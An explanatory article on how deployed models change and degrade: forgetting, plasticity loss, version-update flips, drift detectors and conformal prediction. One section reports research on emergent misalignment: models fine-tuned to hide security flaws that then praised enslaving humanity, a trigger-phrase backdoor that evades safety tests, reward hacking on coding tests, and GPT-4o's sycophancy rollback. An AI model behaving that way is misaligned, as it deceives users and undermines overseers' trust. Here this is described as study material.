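A language model's output depends on its parameters and on the text in front of it, so developers can change its behaviour by changing the text. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If a hospital changes its guideline on antibiotics, staff can replace the document, and the model can use the new version within seconds. Memory features work similarly, but the stored text is notes from earlier conversations. A user can also put a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model will often follow the same pattern on a new case. Researchers call this in-context learning.

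These methods are fast and easy to reverse, since deleting a document or note removes it from future prompts. But the model may ignore or misread a passage, and the search may return the wrong passage, as with the maintenance assistant that presented an outdated procedure. The prompt has limited space, and its information doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless the software saves it. Even when a model's parameters are fixed, its answer to the same question can change because someone has edited a document. Reproducing a decision therefore requires a record of the full prompt as well as the model version.

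Most large language models in use in 2026 take in new information in these ways while in service, and their parameters change when the maker releases a new version. Some companies have shortened the time between versions. In 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it uses reinforcement learning to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, with accepted suggestions as rewards. It releases new versions several times a day. This approach suits the task because users accept or reject a suggestion within seconds and a bad one does little harm.

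Researchers are also trying to make language models store new knowledge in their parameters without people preparing the training data. In SEAL, a system from MIT in 2025, a model writes training examples from a new text, and the software then fine-tunes the model on them. This improved the model's answers to questions about the text when the text was no longer provided. But as the model was fine-tuned on more texts one after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

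## What gets worse when a model learns something new?

SEAL's decline on earlier texts is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill when trained on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, using a small network that learned to add one to a number. When they then taught it to add two, it soon got the first sums wrong. Training can also make a network less able to learn, change its behaviour on subjects absent from the new data, or make some correct answers wrong while the average score rises.

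### Why new training overwrites old skills

A network uses the same parameters to produce many answers, but training adjusts them only to fit the examples it receives. If the old examples are left out, training does not measure how the old answers change.

Suppose a model computes a × size + b × density. Its old task has one case, with size 1, density 0 and correct answer 1. After training on it, a = 1 and b = 0. A new case has size 1, density 1 and correct answer 3. The model gives 1, which is too low by 2. Raising a reduces this error as fast as raising b, so training raises both by 1. The model now gives 2 + 1 = 3 on the new case, but its answer on the old case has gone from the correct 1 to 2.

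The values a = 1 and b = 2 would have fitted both cases, so the model had the capacity for both skills. But training on the new case alone did not favor those values.

A model sometimes still has a skill that it seems to have forgotten. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a little retraining, or a carefully chosen prompt, brought such skills back in language models.

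### Holding important parameters in place

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds a penalty for moving parameters that the old task depends on:

total error = error on the new task + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old training, so the squared term grows as the parameter moves away from it. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the old answers are to that parameter. To estimate it, developers run old inputs through the model, calculate how fast the log-probability of the answer changes with the parameter, and average the squares of those rates. A parameter with a large Fᵢ is hard to move from its old value, while one with Fᵢ near zero can change freely. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

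In the example, b had no effect on the old answer because the density was 0, so F is 0 for b. For a, the usual formula for numerical predictions gives an F of 1. The penalty becomes (λ/2)(a − 1)², and training converges to a = 1 and b = 2, which give the correct answer in both cases.

EWC stores two extra numbers for every parameter, which takes a lot of memory in a model with billions of them. It also scores each parameter separately, so it can miss combinations that matter only together. And it can preserve answers that ought to change. Suppose the right answer for the old case changes from 1 to 3, as it might after concept drift. With λ = 2, the total error is (a − 3)² + (a − 1)², which is smallest at a = 2, halfway between the outdated answer and the current one. EWC is therefore better suited to adding a skill than to replacing a rule that has become wrong.

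### Replaying old data

Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data. In the small example, training on both cases leads directly to a = 1 and b = 2, because a wrong answer on the old case now also counts as an error.

Replaying old examples during training is simple and usually effective, but it requires keeping the old data. A hospital may have to delete patient records, and a company that fine-tunes another firm's model may never have had the original examples. Replay also takes more computation. If half of every batch is old, the model must process twice as many examples to learn from the same number of new ones. The old labels must also still be correct. If a hospital wants to replace the Sepsis-2 definition of sepsis, replaying records labelled under it would teach the model the outdated definition.

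At the extreme, developers discard the old network and train a new one on all the old and new data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, call this the most common way to take in a substantial amount of new data, and note that it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Continuing to train the existing network would be much cheaper, but their experiments showed that this can make the network less able to learn from new data.

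### Networks that stop learning

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new things. Dohare and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet to test how long it lasts. They paired up ImageNet's 1,000 categories to make simple tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on some images from one pair, tested it on others, and then moved the same network on to a new pair. Since later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

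On early tasks, the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model, which uses only a weighted sum of the pixels. At some step sizes they did worse. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a drop in accuracy from 89% to 77%.

In another experiment, the network started with five categories of image and received five more at a time, up to 100. At first, it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain the lower accuracy, because the network kept training on the earlier categories.

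The worst failure involved a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, a standard learning method did well until the first change and then did steadily worse. Even with constant friction, the method improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every attempt.

Many units in the failing networks had gone dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. If the sum becomes negative for every input, small changes to the unit's weights no longer affect its output, so training has no signal to revive it. The weights in the walking robot's network had also grown larger.

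Keeping the weights small therefore helps. With a penalty on large weights, the ImageNet network was still improving after 5,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues got their best results from continual backpropagation, which also resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values during training. In the experiment with 100 categories, this eliminated the loss of learning ability. The penalty alone worked less well for the robot, because it made the weights too small for the robot to stick to a good way of walking.

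Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that such tests exaggerate the danger because they switch abruptly between tasks, whereas the world often changes gradually. The word "sick", for example, gained the sense of "cool" while keeping its old one. Liu and Mou replaced each jump with a series of small steps, for example by mixing a growing share of the new task's data into the old. Across four benchmarks, the networks stayed able to learn for much longer. They argue that a small change moves the best parameter values only slightly, so training can follow them, while a large jump can leave the network stuck at poor values.

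That seems right for many uses, but it does not account for the robot that collapsed on a floor that never changed. A robot's own behaviour alters the data it learns from, so its training can be unstable even when its surroundings stay the same. Loss of plasticity probably matters most for systems that update themselves for months or years without a fresh start. A company that fine-tunes a language model a few times trains it on far fewer than 2,000 tasks. But nobody has tested this systematically at full scale, which Dohare and colleagues considered too expensive.

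### Can developers predict forgetting?

A language model can lose old skills after a single round of fine-tuning, and how much it loses depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for good answers of its own. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B both ways on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average score on other tests by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points, and the other scores did not fall.

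Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern and proposed a general law. They claim that forgetting depends on how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's, whichever method moved them. They measure the distance with the KL divergence:

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old(y) × log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y to a question, and the result is averaged over questions from the new task. The KL divergence is zero if the old and new models assign the same probabilities to every answer. If the old model assigns two answers probabilities of 50% each and the new one assigns them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51. A developer can calculate it without any data from the old tasks, so it would be very useful if the law held.

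To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct. If the image showed a 4, the supervised label might be "0", far from the network's usual answer, while reinforcement learning would reward the "4" it already gives. In this network, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while parameter movement weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC, explained only 58%. In language models, a curve based on KL explained 71%.

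Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is the paper's best evidence, because it changes the distance while keeping the training method the same.

Chen and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but dispute the law. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. It may be weak partly because it combines tasks with vastly different typical KL values. But the law also failed within single tasks. The researchers compared supervised training on a larger model's answers with supervised training on the model's own initial answers. In four of six combinations of model and task, the version with the larger KL forgot less. They estimated KL from only 100 examples, so some of these reversals could be noise.

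Later tests have not resolved the doubts about the law. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate link between KL and forgetting on one data set and often the opposite relation on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the inside of a small language model and links forgetting to damage in its circuits, the groups of internal parts that carry out a skill. The model learned the new task faster with supervised training, but more of its circuits were disrupted.

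For now, KL is more useful as an easily computed warning than as a prediction. A company that still has tests of the old skills should run them. There is stronger evidence that training a model on its own recent answers reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues got most of the benefit without reinforcement learning, by having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and training it on the correct ones. Using only answers from the original model was not enough. Learning from its own answers is not always enough either. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studied models that control robots and found that avoiding forgetting required a large pretrained model and small LoRA corrections as well as learning from the model's own answers. Forgetting returned when any of the three was removed.

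### Side effects far from the training data

Tests of old skills can still miss a change in how a model behaves. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what a bored user might do.

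On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they recommended something harmful or expressed hostility to people. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions.

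Control models showed no such effect when they learned from secure code, or from the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment. It mattered that the assistant was deceiving someone who had asked for help. Another model was trained on examples that contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. Its answers to the open questions became misaligned when the phrase was present but looked normal otherwise, so a safety test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

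Other researchers soon found the effect outside programming. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it by fine-tuning models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives an explanation. A language model learns from text by all kinds of people, including villains. The researchers found that fine-tuning on bad answers had strengthened an internal pattern that was active on text by morally dubious characters. The model gave more misaligned answers when they strengthened this pattern artificially and fewer when they weakened it. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

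As in the small example with a and b, several changes to the parameters would fit the new data. The examples of insecure code don't determine whether the assistant should be harmful only in programming or everywhere. The security class control shows how context can resolve this ambiguity. Anthropic used the same idea in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), where a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to behave badly elsewhere. When Anthropic stated in the training prompts that this kind of cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less.

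### Better on average, worse on some cases

A broad change in behaviour is unusual, but almost any update breaks some individual answers. Suppose a hospital tests an old and a new version of a model on the same 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

Accuracy on 1,000 cases rises from 90% to 92%. The 20 additional right answers are 70 gains minus 50 negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. These flips make up more than half of the new version's 80 errors, and staff have not seen them before. If the 80 errors had fallen at random, about 72 would have been negative flips (8% of the 900 cases the old version got right), so 50 is only about a third fewer than chance would produce.

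The negative flip rate is 5% of all cases (50/1,000), or about 5.6% of the cases the old model got right (50/900). Papers use both measures, and the gap can be large when the old model is weak. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 14% of all cases for an image classifier whose old version was right on two thirds of them. That is about 21% of the cases the old version got right.

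Some flips come from retraining itself, since even two models trained the same way disagree about some cases. Others come from real changes in data or design. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted the flips in six updates of open language models, using six benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Most of the updates were between successive versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 out of most comparisons because the newer model was so much stronger.

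Across the other five updates, the new version got wrong between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. The lowest rate was for the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 on school mathematics, where both versions did well. The highest was for a small update of Mistral on harder mathematics, where 248 of 449 right answers became wrong even though overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The old version solved few of these harder problems, so some of its right answers may have been lucky. A high flip rate therefore does not always mean that users have lost answers they could rely on.

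Replacing a component around the model can have the same effect. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) studied the search step that finds documents for a language model, replacing BM25, a long-established word-matching method, with each of three neural search models. On one set of 3,452 questions, the best neural model found a relevant passage in its top ten results for 2,959 questions, compared with 1,600 for BM25, but it failed on 63 of the 1,600 where BM25 had succeeded. When only the first result counted, the neural models failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded, depending on the model and the collection. Small changes to BM25's settings caused far fewer such failures.

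### Flips are hard to predict

If a company could tell which answers an update had broken, it could send those cases to a person. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs. They used AUC to measure how well each one separated broken answers from answers that stayed right, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new model's low confidence was a good indicator that it had wrongly answered a question the old model got right, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But this assumes someone already knows which old answers were right. Without that assumption, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, where going back to the old version would not help.

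Adding a measure of how much the update had changed the probability of the answer often helped on harder mathematics and on programming. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, adding one such measure raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.78 for the update from Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5, but made no useful difference for Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. No sign worked best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely did better than using the best one. Some of the programming results are fragile because they rest on as few as ten flips.

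### What it costs to prevent them

Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2021, penalizes the new model when its outputs differ from the old model's, and weights the penalty more heavily on examples the old model got right. This encourages the new model to stay correct on those examples while leaving it freer to correct the old model's mistakes.

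Ricci and colleagues propose margin-preserving training for updates that add new categories. New categories compete with the old ones, so the lead that the old model gave the right answer shrinks, and small changes can reverse it. During training, their method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories. For an image from an old category to be counted right, its category then has to outscore the new ones by a wider gap. Developers remove the bonus when the model goes into use, and the old categories keep their wider lead. To limit the harm to the new categories, the method also trains a separate new model in the ordinary way and uses its correct answers as a guide.

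The table shows their results on ImageNet, in percent, for a small network called ResNet-18. The flip rates are shares of all test images from the old categories. The old model had an error rate of 25.6% on its original categories. ELODI, an earlier method, trains several models and teaches a single model to imitate their average.

| Method | Error, old categories | Error, all categories | Negative flips | Main extra cost |
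|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.4 | 32.9 | 9.2 | None |
| Positive-congruent training | 27.7 | 32.7 | 8.1 | Running the old model during training |
| ELODI | 27.3 | 32.1 | 7.6 | Training several models |
| Margin-preserving training | 24.7 | 32.8 | 6.1 | Training a second new model |

Margin-preserving training cuts flips by about a third while leaving the overall error almost unchanged. Its error on the old categories is much lower, so its error on the new ones must be higher than with ordinary training. Another version of the method had a flip rate of 6.0% but raised the overall error to 34.1%. A company adding a new disease to a diagnostic model would have to decide whether steadier answers about the old diseases are worth more mistakes about the new one.

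The remaining option is to keep the old model running and send risky requests back to it. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases, selecting them with measures of how far the update had changed the model. This repaired 26.7% to 30.8% of the negative flips but also undid some of the gains. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one case, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. They chose the measure after seeing the results, so a company choosing in advance might do worse. The company would also have the expense of running two models, and both would have to process every request if the measure compares versions.

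Search systems face a similar trade-off. Irankhah and Arif found that passing on the results of both the old and the new search removes all the retrieval flips, but can double the text the language model has to read. Merging the two lists into ten results kept the text short. With one of the neural models, this reduced the lost questions from 97 to 23, but also reduced the net gain from 1,177 to 873.

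### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI ran into several of these problems at once when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), and said the model could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

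The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the changes' effects.

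The update had scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it decided to launch. Within two days, it concluded from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the update had failed. It first changed the model's standing instructions, late on 27 April, and the next day began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

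## Can anyone tell when a system has become unreliable?

OpenAI learned of the fault in GPT-4o within two days, partly because users could tell from the answers that something was wrong. Mistakes by the scan model are harder to spot. If it clears a patient who is ill, the hospital may find out months later, when symptoms appear, or never, if the patient goes elsewhere. This wait for the true answers is called label delay. Staff who want an earlier warning have to use signals that don't depend on the true answers, and these can miss a failure or raise a false alarm.

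### Four signals

| Signal | When staff have it | A change it can reveal | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A new scanner makes every image brighter | Doctors redefine the disease |
| Outputs | At once | The model raises fewer alarms because the disease is rarer | Doctors redefine the disease |
| Stated confidence | At once | More scores fall near the cut-off | The model is confident and wrong |
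| Errors | When the true answers arrive | More decisions are wrong | One kind of error rises while another falls |

A locked model computes its outputs and confidence from the inputs alone. Under concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes, but the inputs, outputs and confidence look the same as before, so no method can detect the change without at least some correct answers.

Watching inputs can also cause needless alarms. In the earlier example of a model with a cut-off of 52, an input monitor would have raised an alarm when the inputs moved to a region where the model made no mistakes, but not when the right answers changed and the error rate rose ninefold.

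Error rates can mislead too. The scan model has the same overall error rate at both hospitals, but a much smaller share of its alarms are true at the second. The model's outputs do reveal a change, since alarms drop from 180 to 116 per 1,000 patients. A hospital that cares about false alarms has to track them separately from the overall error rate.

### Counting errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues described in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), tracks a model's errors. After i cases it computes the error rate so far, p, and the standard deviation s, which is how far chance typically moves such a rate:

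s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

DDM stores the error rate p and its standard deviation s from when their sum was lowest. It warns when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and signals drift when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s.

Suppose the lowest point came after 1,000 cases, with an error rate of 0.10. The standard deviation is then about 0.0095, so DDM warns when p + s reaches 0.119 and signals drift at about 0.128. If the model now gets every fifth new case wrong, the warning comes after about 106 more cases and the drift signal after about 240. DDM then trains a new model on the cases since the warning, only about 134 in this example. If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

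DDM takes longer to detect a failure after a long period of good performance, because it counts old cases as much as new ones. If the model had run for 10,000 cases at a 10% error rate, the same failure would take about 640 cases to trigger the drift signal.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial data sets in which the right answers changed at known points. On one, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. A perceptron, a simpler model, gained little or nothing on most of the sets. They also tested it on Australian electricity prices, where nobody knows when the drift happened. A decision tree trained on all past data was wrong about 18.7% of the last day's price movements, compared with 10.4% for a tree trained on the recent data that DDM selected. That is a difference of only four errors, because one day has 48 cases. Over the last week, which has 336 cases,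 the error rates were 23.5% for the first tree and 19.9% for the second.

### Comparing two windows

ADWIN, the detector from the retraining experiments, instead chooses its own window of recent cases (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007, *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*). It splits this window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the average error in the two parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, given the size of each part, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change.

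Small changes still take a long time to confirm. The number of new cases ADWIN needs grows with the inverse square of the change's size, so confirming a rise half as large takes about four times as many cases.

Without labels, a detector can compare the inputs from two time windows. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement, such as a scan's average brightness. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each window that falls below that value, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of last month's scans and 65% of this month's have a brightness below 0.5, the largest gap is at least 25 percentage points.

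This test handles one measurement at a time, so it can miss a change in how measurements relate to each other. A detector called D3 trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. Kustitskaya and colleagues used the same idea, training a model to guess which year a student record came from.

### The price of an alarm

Suppose a detector checks the scan model every day and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. It will raise an average of 3.65 false alarms a year. If a harmful change happens once every two years and the detector always catches it, only about one alarm in eight is real. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, and a company that retrains the model at every alarm will do so needlessly about seven times for each time it needs to.

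A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the true ones. This is easiest to see in CUSUM, a method from factory quality control that keeps a running total S:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + e − p₀ − δ)

Here e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, p₀ is the normal error rate, and δ is a small allowance. The total drifts back towards zero while the error rate is normal and climbs when errors become more frequent. CUSUM raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold λ.

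With p₀ = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, a jump in the error rate to 35% adds 0.24 per case on average. The total reaches a threshold of 25 after about 104 cases and a threshold of 50 after about 208. But *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold. If the failure lasts, a higher threshold is therefore usually worth the longer wait. Label delay adds to that wait, so a hospital that gets its true answers three months late will also get its alarm at least three months late.

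### Does the verdict depend on the window?

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that drift detection is ill-posed, meaning that the question of whether data has drifted has no well-defined answer. A detector compares samples that someone has to choose. In the paper's example, a reading has a standard deviation of 1 while its average rises slowly from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps.

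Cutting the record in half gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, a gap of 5, although the real difference between start and end is 10. Moving the cut does not help, because in a steady rise the gap between the two averages stays at about 5. With one reading per step, a detector that compares the latest ten readings with the ten before them finds a gap of only 1. That is about 2.2 times what chance typically produces, too small to raise an alarm set at three standard deviations. The gap between the two halves is about 25 times the chance level, so the same drift can be obvious or go undetected depending on the window.

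Another objection to drift detectors is that nobody can check whether their alarms are correct, because real data doesn't come with a record of when it drifted. Researchers often rely instead on improved accuracy in the monitored model as evidence that a detector works. But a detector that raises many alarms causes the model to be retrained often on recent data, which can improve accuracy even if the alarms are random.

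Gower-Winter and colleagues tested how much detectors contribute by comparing them with simpler approaches on 11 data streams, using default settings throughout. They attached DDM, ADWIN and two kinds of input-based detector to two simple learners and restarted the learner at each alarm. They also retrained random forests on a schedule, without checking for drift, using either all past data or only the latest block.

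The choice of model mattered more than the detector. On Rialto, an image data set with ten classes, a simple tree scored 27.3% alone and 55.8% with the best detector, while the forest that retrained on all past data scored 81.3%. Two forests that update after every example did best overall, and only one of them uses drift detectors. When these two updated only as often as the scheduled forests, one of the scheduled forests had the highest accuracy on all 11 streams, though sometimes by less than a point.

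These results are good evidence that a team that can retrain freely may not need a detector. However, accuracy on such streams can be misleading. On one of them, a rule that repeated the last correct label scored 91.4%, more than any learning method, because the same label tends to occur many times in a row.

The experiments also don't cover a hospital that can't retrain at will and needs to know whether to switch its system off. That hospital should ask whether the model missed more than 15% of ill patients this quarter, rather than whether the distribution has changed. The question has a definite answer once the true diagnoses arrive, and the hospital can choose the period because it is accountable for it. Gower-Winter and colleagues don't dismiss detection, but they want detectors to show where and how the data changed, which a yes-or-no alarm cannot do.

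### When the model adapts before the alarm

A model that learns from every example can correct its mistakes before a detector has counted enough of them to raise an alarm. Minato and colleagues call this the blind spot paradox. They studied the adaptive random forest, an ensemble described earlier that replaces failing trees while the others keep learning. A separate CUSUM monitor tracked the forest's errors so it could alert a person.

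With a threshold of 25, the monitor caught none of the smallest changes, 92% of those that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, and only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points. It missed most of the largest changes because the forest recovered too quickly. A jump of 50 points adds 0.49 per case to the monitor's total, which would take about 51 cases to reach 25. The forest recovered sooner than that, so the total peaked at about 19 on average.

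The researchers then switched off parts of the forest to see which part hid the change. Ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra errors, and the first tree replacement removed only 0.71%. But in some runs that small share determined whether the monitor caught the change. With a threshold of 50 and a jump of 33 points, the monitor caught 49 changes in 100 when the forest could not replace trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it worked normally.

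On simulated financial data, a related monitor called Page–Hinkley detected 932 of 1,080 changes when applied to a plain tree and none when applied to the adaptive forest. But on a noisier set of insect sensor readings with one real change, it raised 7 alarms with the plain tree and 86 with the forest, because the forest kept replacing trees unnecessarily and each untrained replacement caused new errors.

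A missed alarm does little harm if the alarm's only purpose is to trigger retraining, since the forest has already recovered. But a bank would still want to know that fraudsters had changed their methods, and someone may need to review the cases decided during the burst of errors. The forest recovered this quickly only because it received each true answer before the next case. If those answers arrived much later, it would adapt more slowly and the errors would last longer.

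Choosing a suitable detector helps. ADWIN, which compares averages instead of adding up evidence, caught 1,063 of the 1,080 financial changes. But its results depend on its settings, and in River, a common software library, it checks for drift only every 32 cases by default. In another test, it missed more than half of the changes that raised the error rate by over 35 percentage points when it used that default, but fewer than 5% of changes above 30 points when it checked after every case. ADWIN also did badly on the insect data.

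Another solution is to stop the forest from adapting. Page–Hinkley detected 913 of the 1,080 changes when the forest was frozen. But in a separate test, the frozen forest's accuracy was about 24 points below the adaptive one's after the most severe change. A company could run a frozen copy beside the adaptive model and monitor the copy's errors, though this would mean running two models. Minato and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

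### A common test for detectors

Comparisons of detectors are hard to trust if the result depends on both the window and the model. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) shows how unstable the rankings are. On one data set with gradual drift, DDM had the best score of three detectors when it monitored one model and the worst when it monitored another. The score combined detection delay, missed changes and the time between false alarms.

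Their proposal can be read as a partial answer to both criticisms. All detectors watch the same simple classifier, and the researchers fix in advance how long after a known change an alarm still counts. An alarm within that time is a true detection, further alarms in the same period are repeats, and any other alarm is false. The overall score is:

score = share of changes found × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − average delay / longest allowed delay)

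The share of false alarms excludes repeat alarms. A detector that finds 8 of 10 changes, raises 2 false alarms and on average uses a quarter of the allowed time scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48.

One study tested ten drift detectors on 16 data sets with nine versions of the classifier. ADWIN found the most changes but raised many false alarms. DDM and Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but were slow to detect changes. No detector was best on every measure, and gradual drift was generally harder to detect than sudden drift. All the detectors ran on default settings, which probably made some of them perform worse than they could have.

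The benchmark states how long after a change an alarm still counts as correct, but this choice still affects the results, since a longer window would turn some false alarms into true ones. The benchmark also requires known dates of change, so it can't show whether an alarm at a real bank or hospital was correct. The shared classifier forgets old cases, so its errors fade after a change, and slow detectors may therefore lose points for the reason Minato and colleagues describe.

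### Answers with a margin

Developers can have a system output a measure of uncertainty with each answer, instead of watching for failure from outside. Conformal prediction does this for almost any model by replacing the single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Developers take 99 past patients whom the model has not trained on, and measure how far each prediction was from the actual stay. If the 90th smallest of these errors is three days, the system turns a prediction of six days into "three to nine days". If a new patient is like the other 99, the error for that patient is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest and the range contains the true stay. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the set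 might be "ill", "healthy", or both if neither can be ruled out.

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 patients was equally likely. A shift over time violates this assumption because the newest patient differs systematically from the earlier ones. If a new discharge policy doubles the model's errors, the three-day margin covers only the patients whose errors would previously have been under 1.5 days, but the system still reports 90% coverage.

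Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction that learns from each result:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

The target error rate α is 0.1 for 90% coverage, and err(t) is 1 if the true answer fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). The system uses α(t) in place of α to set the next range, and a lower α(t) gives a wider range. With a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

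This gives a guarantee for any sequence of data, however much it shifts. If α(t) falls below zero, the system outputs every possible answer, so it can't miss and α(t) rises again. If α(t) exceeds one, the system outputs no answer, so it must miss and α(t) falls. It thus stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps then gives:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side after 10,000 steps is 0.905/50, or about 0.018, so between 8.2% and 11.8% of the ranges will miss. After only 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.18, which guarantees very little.

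Gibbs and Candès applied the method to daily changes in share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far short of 90% coverage, while the adaptive ranges stayed near it. Gibbs and Candès present four shares in detail, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

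The guarantee covers only a long-run average, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the ordinary one. Misses can come in runs. If α(t) started at 0.1, the system could miss 23 times in a row before α(t) fell below zero. After 1,800 hits in a row, α(t) would reach 1, and the system could then miss more than 200 times in a row. A hospital system that had been reliable for years could therefore give every patient a wrong range during an epidemic without breaking the guarantee.

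A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the widths of the ranges fluctuate more. With γ = 0.05, the limit after 10,000 steps shrinks to 0.0019, but from the same start, three misses in a row make the system output every possible answer, which is always correct but useless. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version that adapts to the size of the shift and gives limits on coverage over shorter periods, under further assumptions about the data. All these versions need to keep receiving the true answers.

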